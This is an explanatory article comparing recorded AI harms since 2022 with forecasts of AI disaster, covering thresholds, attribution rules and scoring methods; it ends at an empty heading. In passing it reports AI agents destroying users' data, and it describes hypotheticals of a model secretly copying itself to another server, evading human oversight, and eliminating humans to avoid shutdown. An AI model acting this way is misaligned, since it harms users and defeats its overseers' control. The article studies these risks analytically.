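# AI harms since 2022 compared with earlier forecasts of AI disaster

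## The forecasts, the record and how the two can be compared

Forecasts of AI disaster predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause mass deaths, very large financial losses or, at the extreme, human extinction. Researchers have published such warnings for decades, and company leaders, forecasting websites and sceptics now make their own forecasts. Some forecasters named a size and a date, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. Meanwhile, AI has done harm. Criminals have used it to break into computer networks, families have blamed chatbots for suicides, and automated cars have killed people. AI agents, which can use software tools to take actions such as running commands, have destroyed data that their users wanted to keep. Armed forces have used AI to help choose targets. The comparison covers the period from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2026.

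The record is made up of incidents, which are events in which someone reports that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that recorded harm incidents have surged as more people and firms use AI. A rising count does not by itself confirm any forecast, because incidents differ so much in kind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists both a $25.6 million scam that criminals carried out with AI's help and an AI system's accidental deletion of all of a company's code. Whether deliberate misuse by people or an accident caused by AI counts towards a forecast depends on how the forecaster worded it.

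### Who made the forecasts, and in what form

The best-known warnings come from researchers and company leaders, and most are hard to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. As quoted, neither estimate has a deadline. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI spoke of a threat to humanity's existence without giving a probability.

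Other forecasters made plain predictions, which state that something will happen without giving a probability. One of these, reproduced on Manifold, a website where users bet mostly play money on future events, said that the first real AI safety incident would happen in 2025. The forecaster added that the incident would most likely harm no one and might consist of a model secretly copying itself to another server. This prediction gave a date but set no minimum amount of harm.

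A scenario is a story of how a disaster could come about, step by step, usually without a date. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the most famous one, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers give a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine eliminates humans because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. The story is an argument about how a disaster could happen, so later events can make it look more or less plausible but cannot prove it right or wrong by a given year.

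Forecasting platforms and tournaments produce probabilities that events will happen by a given date. Metaculus, the platform whose AI questions come up most often, asks users for probabilities and combines them into a community prediction, which is the median forecast with recent forecasts given more weight. An outlier affects a median less than an average. If three users say 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, while the plain average is 53%. On Manifold, the probability is a price that moves as users buy and sell.

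The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited 170 people, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Half were specialists in the risks and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The term "superforecaster" comes from a contest that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of members of the public answered about 500 questions in it, such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before May 10, 2014, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021). Superforecasters routinely placed in the top 2% for accuracy.

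Sceptics also make forecasts, though often vague ones. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Carlini (2024) complained that people with confident opinions say "AIs can never reason" and avoid claims that an experiment could refute. Carlini then asked readers about 30 questions with dates attached, including one on the damage AI would do. Many of those who gave low figures for damage justified them with a prediction that can be checked, that nobody would connect AI directly to large critical infrastructure within six years (Carlini, 2025).

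### The three parts of a forecast that can be checked

*Propel AI hands-on session* (Potts, 2025), a worksheet for a forecasting exercise at Stanford University, includes a threshold, a deadline and an attribution rule in a single forecasting question. Participants had to judge whether, before January 1, 2030, an autonomous AI would cause harm costing over $1 billion without deliberate human guidance. The billion dollars is the threshold, the least number of deaths or amount of damage at which an event counts. January 1, 2030 is the deadline. The condition about human guidance is the attribution rule, which settles whether the harm was AI's doing. If any of the three is missing, two honest people can disagree about whether the same event fulfilled the forecast.

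Combining deaths and financial damage in a single threshold requires a dollar value for each death. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* set that value at $10 million. An accident with 40 deaths and $600 million in damage would therefore reach the $1 billion threshold, though it falls well short of both 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The question excluded falls in a company's share price after its AI says something embarrassing, which could otherwise have reached the threshold on their own.

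The full written terms of a question, called its resolution criteria, decide whether it ends as Yes or No. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include the clairvoyance test, a check devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could truly see the future could say for certain whether the event happened. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example that has trouble passing, because there is no settled way to tell one kind of AI goal from another. Metaculus staff can close a question as Ambiguous when the facts stay unclear, or annul it when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Forecasters get no score in either case.

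### Three rules for attributing harm to AI

Attribution causes the most trouble of the three parts. Forecasters and lawmakers have worded it in many ways, but most versions are close to one of three rules.

Under the **malfunction rule**, a harm counts only if the AI behaved unexpectedly, not if a person directed it to cause the harm. Potts' condition and the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* both follow this rule.

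Under the **primary-cause rule**, a harm counts if the AI, rather than a person or other software, was mainly at fault. In Carlini's damage question, as copied in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, fault means legal or moral blame. For example, if a bridge designed by an AI falls, the AI is to blame if no human reviewed the design, but an engineer who reviewed and approved it knowing that the AI could err is to blame instead.

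Under the **contribution rule**, a harm counts if AI played a substantial part in it, including as a tool that people used. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, uses a version of this rule (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law concerns the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, for example by giving expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon.

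A hypothetical example shows how much the rules differ. During a heat wave, an electricity company lets an AI agent decide which districts lose power when supply runs short. One district loses power and 120 people die, which exceeds a threshold of 100 deaths. The cases in the table differ only in how the power went off.

| How the power went off | Malfunction rule | Primary-cause rule | Contribution rule |
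|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads its map and cuts the wrong district; nobody checks | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The agent makes the same mistake; an engineer reviews the order and approves it | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| An intruder tells the agent to do as much harm as it can; the agent plans and does the rest | Does not count | Disputed | Counts |
| An intruder plans the attack and has a chatbot write essential parts of the code | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

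The disputed case is an intruder who gives an order and leaves the planning to the AI. Under Carlini's wording, the intruder is surely to blame, both legally and morally. But the creator of the billion-dollar question on Manifold told a trader that a disaster would count if a human merely ordered it and the AI worked out the details, but not if the AI served only as a research assistant. As AI agents take over more of the work in an attack, more events will be classified differently under the two criteria.

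Question writers also disagree about whether to count harm caused by negligence. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* requires that the AI's actions be unexpected and that its operators could not reasonably have predicted them. It excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. If the electricity company had known that its agent misread maps, the 120 deaths would not count even in the first row. The person who wrote the billion-dollar question took nearly the opposite view, saying that the answer is a clear Yes if an AI causes a disaster because people skipped the checks their contract required.

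The contribution rule also needs a limit, or it would count every crime whose perpetrator once consulted a chatbot. The usual test is what would have happened without the AI. The same Manifold author would not count a case where terrorists use ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb that they could have built from a manual, but would count one where ChatGPT invents a far more powerful type of bomb. California's legislators drew a similar line by excluding information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

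Even careful wording leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* required a direct and unambiguous link to AI. One trader objected that nothing would ever resolve Yes on those terms, and that this "will say more about the resolver than the question". Incident databases use some of the loosest attribution rules. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, both cover harm to which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads". An event can therefore count as an incident and still fail every forecast's attribution rule except the broadest.

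### One large event or many small ones

If automated cars killed 150 people over four years, one in each of 150 crashes, AI would meet a 100-death threshold that applies to a running total, but not one that applies to a single event. The billion-dollar question excludes cumulative damage, and SB 53 refers to a "single incident". Carlini chose a middle course and added up all harm within any three days. That is still close to a single-event rule, because cars would have to kill about 12,000 people a year for an average three-day period to include 100 deaths.

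Most forecasters ask about single events. On Manifold, one trader asked whether 100 deaths from AI medical errors, spread over months or years, would satisfy a question that required a billion deaths. The trader added that few people expect Manifold to survive a catastrophe of that size, and that a "more resolvable" question might cover a sudden disaster in the style of September 11, 2001, in which AI directly killed at least 100 people. Running totals also have a practical drawback, because they grow with use. Automated cars could eventually kill 1,000 people even if they were safer than human drivers and saved lives on balance. In Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths*, the question's creator accepted that such a total would resolve the question Yes, although the written criteria require one incident or a clearly linked chain.

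The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", and much of the early writing on AI risk describes a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh proposes instead an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock makes them collapse. Someone who accepts this hypothesis would not expect the important harm to appear as one event with 100 deaths.

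In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue on practical grounds against counting events one at a time. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody can tell for a single conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI, and there is no single day on which the disaster occurs. To deal with a similar problem, EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures that share a root cause. Most AI law has no such provision.

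It is also not always clear where one event stops. Sidhu and colleagues list this as one of the field's unsolved problems, since the same failure can recur, or one model can harm people in many separate places, and either could be counted as one incident or many. The billion-dollar question has the same problem. Its author excludes cumulative damage, yet gives as an example of a qualifying incident a chatbot that convinces 100 people to commit suicide. If the 100 conversations took place over two years, it is hard to tell whether to follow the exclusion or the example.

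### What a probability can be held to

Probability forecasts can be tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Testing this takes many questions, because a single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 20% was right. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared superforecasters with ordinary users of an open forecasting site on 108 geopolitical questions. The superforecasters' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 1.4 percentage points on average, and the ordinary users' by 6.8. The ordinary users did particularly badly with unlikely outcomes. Those they rated at about 0.4% happened 6.5% of the time.

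That error matters for disasters, which most people also rate as unlikely. But Karvetski works for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, and the questions stayed open for 214 days on average. Forecasters who do well over that period may not do well on AI disasters with deadlines years or decades away, and too few cases have been settled to know.

A forecaster also needs the base rate, which is how often an event happens without any special cause. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, for example, were $10.3 billion in 2022, before criminals had much use of chatbots, and nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Large thefts were already common, so a large theft in 2026 is weak evidence of an AI disaster unless investigators can show what AI contributed. The doubling of losses is more suggestive,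 but the totals do not separate crimes that depended on AI from crimes that would have happened without it.

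## What the forecasts said: thresholds, dates and probabilities

Ten general forecasts of AI harm have thresholds ranging from $100 million in damage to the death of a tenth of humanity. Six of the ten come from sites that anyone can join. Two of these are Metaculus questions, and a third is Manifold's billion-dollar question. A fourth, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, is a user's copy of Carlini's damage question. The other two are Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* and Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*.

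For the remaining four, organisers recruited or screened the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results Hadshar reported, and runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. Samotsvety (2024), a small forecasting group, published its members' estimates for a range of catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

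The table orders the thresholds from fewest deaths to most. It converts thresholds stated only in money to deaths at Manifold's rate of $10 million per death.

| Forecast | Threshold | Deadline | Attribution rule | Probability | Date of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, loss of control (26 traders) | Over $100 million | End of 2026 | Malfunction | 25% | May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | Probably contribution | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | May–June 2026 |
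| Metaculus (136 forecasters) | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2031 | Malfunction | 80% | January 2025 |
| Manifold, by year (71 traders) | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2030 | Primary cause | 71% | October 2025 |
| Manifold, Carlini's question (3 traders) | 1,000 deaths or $1 billion within three days | 2027 | Primary cause | 15% | December 2025 |
| Metaculus (37 forecasters) | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | Malfunction | 25% | December 2024 |
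| Manifold, blame for deaths (6 traders) | 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | Primary cause, loosely worded | 73% | February 2026 |
| Saeri and colleagues (34–163 experts per risk) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | September 2030 | Contribution | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | September–November 2025 |
| Samotsvety (6 estimates) | Over 1 million deaths in one year | 2034 | Contribution | 10% | October 2024 |
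| Hadshar, 2022 tournament (169 forecasters) | Over a tenth of humanity | 2030 | Probably contribution | Experts 0.35%, superforecasters 0.01% | June–October 2022 |

An event can meet most of the thresholds through either deaths or financial damage. At $10 million per death, 100 deaths are equivalent to $1 billion. LEAP and the Delphi study both set the financial threshold at $100 billion. LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths comes to only $500 million, 200 times less than that, so its forecast is mostly about deaths. The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths comes to $10 trillion, 100 times its financial threshold, so a disaster that killed nobody could easily qualify.

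Some of the probabilities come from very few people. A Manifold price set by three or six traders is close to a personal opinion, since one confident bettor can move it a long way. The Metaculus figure of 25% is hardly more reliable, because only half of its 37 forecasters gave answers between 8% and 60%.

### The lowest thresholds

To count in the loss-of-control question, an AI must act "in ways not intended by its developers", evade human oversight or do harm on its own. The answer is No if people misused the AI, or if it was "operating as designed (even if harmful)". A trading program that lost $200 million by following a bad strategy as its makers intended would therefore not count. One trader found it hard to imagine a $100 million loss of control by an AI that could not also install itself permanently on unsecured servers. The written definition is broader, and could cover an agent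 that only deleted the wrong company's data.

The LEAP panel looked much further ahead, to 2050. Its superforecasters gave a higher probability than its experts, although superforecasters are usually more sceptical about AI disasters. The low threshold may explain this, because a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people and the forecast covered a long period. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Cyberattacks and weapons usually involve people who mean to do harm, so the respondents seem to have applied something close to the contribution rule.

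The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected a major harm event with "a one-in-four chance of such an event happening by 2031". That figure may be conditional, like the one in the sentence before it, which gives a 50% chance that a major harm event happens by 2035 if one happens at all. If so, the experts' outright probability by 2031 is a quarter of 62%, or about 16%, and the superforecasters' is about 18%.

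The arithmetic supports this reading. Half of 62% is 31%, the experts' outright probability by 2035. If 25% were their outright probability by 2031, it would rise by 25 percentage points in the first five years and only six in the next four. A quarter of the 62% by 2031 and half by 2035 is a much more natural spread. The 16% is still approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the exact median of the combined forecast.

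LEAP's published wording has misled readers before. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how LEAP once asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" to describe AI progress. The report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and the LEAP team corrected it.

### 100 deaths or $1 billion

A Metaculus question has the highest probability in the table, 80%, despite having the strictest attribution rule. The event must be "precipitated by AI malfunction". The question excludes disasters that a person ordered and those that people let happen by failing to monitor the AI. For example, a $2 billion theft by someone using AI would not count. The middle half of the 136 forecasters gave probabilities between 67% and 85%.

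That is hard to reconcile with LEAP's 16%. Any accident that kills 100 people also passes LEAP's threshold of 50, and LEAP's attribution rule appears to be wider. Accepting both figures means expecting most of the difference to come from malfunctions that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill fewer than 50 people. A long outage at a major online service might do that. Or the two groups may just disagree, and they answered about 16 months apart.

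On Manifold, traders bet on the same threshold separately for each year. In October 2025 they gave these probabilities that an incident would have happened by the end of the year shown:

| End of year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 25% | 45% | 54% | 62% | 71% |

Of the 71 percentage points of total risk, 37 fall in 2026 and 2027, and each later year adds only eight or nine. The figure for 2026 is 25%, the same probability that traders on the loss-of-control question gave to a loss a tenth as large. The two may match partly because the billion-dollar question also covers attacks that a person orders and an AI plans. The loss-of-control traders also had only seven or eight months of 2026 left when they set their price.

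The creator of the billion-dollar question set further limits. The AI must be "sufficiently advanced", which excludes ordinary software bugs and simple systems such as speech recognition. A military strike by AI-led hardware counts if it was "unintended by its operators" and would not have happened under manual control. An intended strike on a target that AI helped to choose would not count, even if it killed many people.

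The creator's ruling on code may exclude even more. One trader wondered whether ChatGPT had written the faulty code behind the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. The creator was reluctant to blame the AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code, remarking that "nobody blames AI for the bugs in their code". Programmers now approve large amounts of AI-written code, and on this view they would usually be at fault if an error in it caused a disaster.

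If a year has borderline events but no clear one, the creator plans to mark it N/A, which cancels that year's bets. One trader complained that this would wipe out fairly earned profits and suggested resolving the year to a percentage instead. The creator was willing to consider 50% but thought finer gradations would be too subjective.

### 1,000 deaths

Carlini's question has the same financial threshold as Manifold's, but its death threshold is ten times higher. Carlini expressed damage as "X thousand deaths, or X billion dollars", which in effect values a death at $1 million, a tenth of Manifold's figure. For automated cars, only "at-fault deaths" count, so deaths in a crash caused by another driver are excluded.

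The three traders on Manifold put 64% on the lowest bracket, which ends at 100 deaths or $100 million. They put 5% on each of the top three brackets, which cover tolls of 1,000 deaths or $1 billion and up. Yet the site displayed an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that figure comes from the 5% on the open-ended top bracket, so it is a poor measure of what the traders thought likely.

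Carlini's readers instead each gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true figure, once for 2027 and once for 2030. Carlini (2025) reported that most had damage figures above a few billion dollars, and that everyone whose range included a million deaths or $1 trillion in damage also included zero. Those wide ranges were sensible for such an uncertain question, but the readers were badly overconfident on others. Their ranges for how well AI would do in a programming contest overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right.

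Two further forecasts with a threshold of 1,000 deaths differ widely, at 25% on Metaculus and 73% on Manifold. The Metaculus question could also resolve Yes through $200 billion in damage, which should have raised its figure. The Manifold question allowed four more years, but its attribution rule probably explains more of the gap. It requires an official report or a major news article stating that AI was "a primary cause of those deaths, not just a minor factor". AI need not be the only primary cause, so humans may share responsibility, and misuse of AI counts as well as AI failure.

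One Manifold trader who bet on Yes linked to a news article about AI weapons in Ukraine and thought such weapons were likely to kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. On Metaculus, a weapon that killed its intended targets would not count, because nothing malfunctioned. The Manifold market's creator also decided to count deaths from automated cars cumulatively, which makes Yes even more likely.

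The two Metaculus questions are easier to combine because both use the malfunction rule and have the same deadline. Any event that reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one, so subtracting 25% from 80% leaves a probability of about 55% for a malfunction that passes 100 deaths or $1 billion but stays below 1,000 deaths and $200 billion. This is only a rough estimate, because the crowds differed in size and the figures are a month apart. It suggests that most forecasters expected an accident on the scale of a large industrial disaster, and that a minority expected something much worse.

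### A million deaths

The Delphi study has the most alarming near-term figures. For each of 24 risks, experts split 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In one scenario, they assumed that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks. Dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, then had the highest average probability of catastrophe by 2030, at 21.5%, followed by AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. If organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts put each of these at 12%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

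Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* led with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but explained further down that the experts used a much wider definition. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, covers ten kinds of harm, and experts had to choose the highest level that any of them reached. A "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy" is therefore catastrophic even if nobody dies. The experts also judged harm "over the next 5 years" and didn't have to tie it to one event, so many small losses could add up to $100 billion.

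The breadth of the Delphi study's definition of catastrophe may explain why its estimates conflict with LEAP's. Both studies set the financial threshold at $100 billion, but the Delphi study set the death threshold at a million and LEAP set it at 50. If only deaths and money counted, a Delphi catastrophe should therefore be less likely. Yet the Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, while LEAP's estimate for all AI causes by 2031 was about 16%. The Delphi study's inclusion of intangible and cumulative harms could account for the difference, as could its choice of experts. Saeri and colleagues note that their participants were risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, that people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part, and that each expert rated only risks within their own field.

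The scale also omitted losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial run because some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the level below, "severe", ending at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct option to choose.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability of the 18 risks, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. An AI arms race could cause several at once, and a world that avoided one might well avoid the others. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the risks as if they were independent, which would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if each had a 10% chance.

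Samotsvety used a stricter threshold, more than a million direct deaths within a single year, and still put the probability at 10%. The six estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, which average 17%. The group instead took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates more weight, and got 9.7%.

One member explained how they reached a high estimate. They gave a 40% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within ten years. They put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived in that time and 20% if it didn't, for a total of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, or 40%. Most of that total comes from the case where superintelligence arrives within ten years. The forecaster also assumed that deaths in AI-powered wars would count.

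Samotsvety used a broad rule for attributing deaths to AI. If someone used an AI-invented biological weapon in a third world war, Samotsvety would list the deaths under AI, biological weapons and war. The Manifold question about a million deaths from rogue AI combines separate incidents within 365 days, but excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI "serves merely as a tool or assistant", with war as the example. Deaths in the same war could therefore count towards Samotsvety's forecast but not Manifold's.

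### A tenth of humanity

The probabilities are much lower at the top of the table. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2030. The superforecasters gave 0.01%. For 2100, the figures were 12% and 2.13%, according to Hadshar. Both groups therefore placed most of the risk after 2030, so a few years without such a catastrophe would be almost no evidence against their forecasts.

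Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. The two sides discussed their views for four months, with rewards for sharing good arguments, but came no closer to agreement. The worried participants may still be right about the long run, but accurate short-run forecasts would be little evidence of that, because their short-run forecasts were not unusual.

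In 2026 the LEAP panel answered a similar question under two assumptions about the speed of AI progress. If AI remained a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rose to 1% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe.

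Larger groups of forecasters also disagree about risks at this scale. By October 2024, 384 people had answered a question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) about whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The median answer was 30%, and the middle half ranged from 10% to about 67%. The 30% assumes that a global catastrophe occurs, so the probability of an AI catastrophe also depends on how likely a global catastrophe is.

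## How a forecast is scored while its deadline is still open

Eight of the ten forecasts in the table have deadlines in 2030 or later, so nobody can mark them right or wrong yet. But we can work out how well a forecast fits the years that have already passed. The method builds on how forecasters score questions that have closed.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

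(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's own formula added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives the scale as 0 to 2.

Two closed Metaculus questions show how the score is calculated. In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*, 32 forecasters gave a 35% chance that an attack making important use of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would happen before September 30, 2024. The question resolved No, so the score was 0.35² = 0.1225. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), 82 forecasters gave a final 0.5% chance that people would widely attribute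 such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. That question also resolved No, so the score was 0.005² = 0.000025.

Forecasters get the best Brier score on average by stating what they believe. Not every scoring method has this property, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates with a die. If the score were the probability given to the actual result, someone who knew that a six has a one-in-six chance would do better by saying 5%. With the Brier score, where lower is better, saying one in six has an expected score of 0.139, against 0.153 for 5% and 0.157 for 30%.

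A score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster showed some skill. With rare disasters, skill can improve the score by almost nothing. If an event happens once in 200 cases, a person who always says 0.5% scores about 0.005 on the ordinary scale without knowing anything about any particular case.

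### First, last and average forecasts

The tiny score on the infrastructure question is therefore weak evidence of skill. By the last day of 2024, the question had only hours left, and anyone who followed the news could see that no such disaster had happened. A forecast of 10% that day would have been twenty times the crowd's probability and still scored 0.01.

Forecasting sites score forecasts over the whole time a question is open, to avoid rewarding people for stating the obvious at the end. Good Judgment Open calculates a Brier score for each day and averages them. Metaculus averages its Baseline score over time. For a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability given to what happened. The formula gives 0 to someone who always says 50% and 100 to someone who is certain and right.

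The infrastructure crowd had thought the disaster unlikely all along, and its Baseline score was 95.1, the same as for a constant forecast of 3%. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had almost the same wording as the 35% question and a deadline three months later. Its last forecast was 0.4%, slightly better than the infrastructure crowd's, but its Baseline score was only 16.2, the same as for a constant forecast of 44%. Constant forecasts of 3% and 44% would have Brier scores of about 0.001 and 0.19, a large difference that does not show in the last forecasts.

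A forecaster's first forecast is a better test than the last, because the forecaster cannot yet have learned anything from the passing of time. Metaculus also publishes a "spot" score based on a single moment, which for the infrastructure question was two days after it opened. However, early forecasts may come from only a few people. Time-averaging uses everyone's forecasts, but it gives a small advantage to people who keep lowering their estimates as a deadline approaches. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes this as more "grinding" than "talent".

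A question about whether a disaster will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes at any time, but it can resolve No only at the end. This can distort forecasters' scores. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. If only the days before the answer counted, a forecaster could predict nearly 100% at first, when Yes was the only possible result, and lower the figure later. To prevent this, Metaculus gives the days between an early Yes and the planned closing date a score of 0 and includes them in the average. Anyone who reviews AI forecasts in 2026 faces the same problem. Any question with a 2031 deadline that events have already settled will have resolved Yes, so a review of settled questions alone would make the pessimists look more accurate than they are.

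No scoring method can identify who is good at forecasting very rare events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two hypothetical forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better using the Brier score, and about a hundred million using a logarithmic score, the kind Metaculus uses.

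The logarithmic score heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to a disaster that then happens. Forecasters who gave the disaster 5% and 0.1% would have nearly equal Brier scores, 0.90 and 0.998, but logarithmic scores of −3.0 and −6.9. According to the essay, this gives forecasters who are unsure how likely a rare disaster is a reason to choose the high end of their range.

### Two years without an event

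In January 2025, the Metaculus community gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill 100 people or cost $1 billion before 2032. A hypothetical sceptic gave the same question 10% that day. The calculation assumes that no qualifying event had happened by December 5, 2026. Whether that is true depends on the record and the attribution rule, but the calculation shows how much it would matter.

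The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every day. If r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years, the chance of no event in that time is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The Metaculus forecasters put the chance of no event at 20% for the 6.94 years from January 22, 2025 to the end of 2031. Solving e^(−6.94r) = 0.2 gives a rate of about 0.23 a year, or a 21% chance of an event in any one year.

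By December 5, 2026, 1.87 years had passed. At a rate of 0.23 a year, the chance that nothing would happen in that time is about 65%, so people who believed the 80% forecast should have thought it more likely than not that nothing would have happened yet. The sceptic's rate of about 0.015 a year gives a 97% chance.

The ratio of these two chances, 97% to 65%, is called the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecast over the other, and here it is about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the sceptic's. Someone who had given the two forecasts equal weight should now give 60% to the sceptic's and 40% to the Metaculus one.

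If the deadline passed at the end of 2031 without a qualifying event, the ratio would favour the sceptic by only 90% to 20%, or 4.5 to 1. A single qualifying event at any time before then would favour the Metaculus forecast by 80% to 10%, or 8 to 1.

The 80% forecast should also fall as time passes without an event, even if nobody learns anything new about AI. It originally implied a 65% chance of no event by December 2026 and a 20% chance of none by the end of 2031. With no event so far, the chance of reaching the deadline without one is now 20 divided by 65, or about 31%, which leaves a 69% chance of an event. Forecasters can therefore drop from 80% to 69% without changing their minds about the danger. If they still say 80%, they have become more worried, because fitting that probability into the remaining five years requires a rate of about 0.32 a year.

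Few people are sure of the rate, however, so a quiet period should also make them doubt the higher estimates. Someone who gave equal weight to the 80% and 10% forecasts in January 2025 would have put the risk at 45%. With no disaster by December 2026, that figure should fall to about 32%. Someone who also started at 45% but was certain of a constant rate would be at 35%.

A few months without an event provide almost no evidence about a forecast with a distant deadline. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of whether a major AI harm event would happen by 2050. Experts put the probability at 62% and superforecasters at 70%. If the risk is constant over time, both forecasts imply a chance of about 98% that no such event would happen by early December.

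### When the risk is rising

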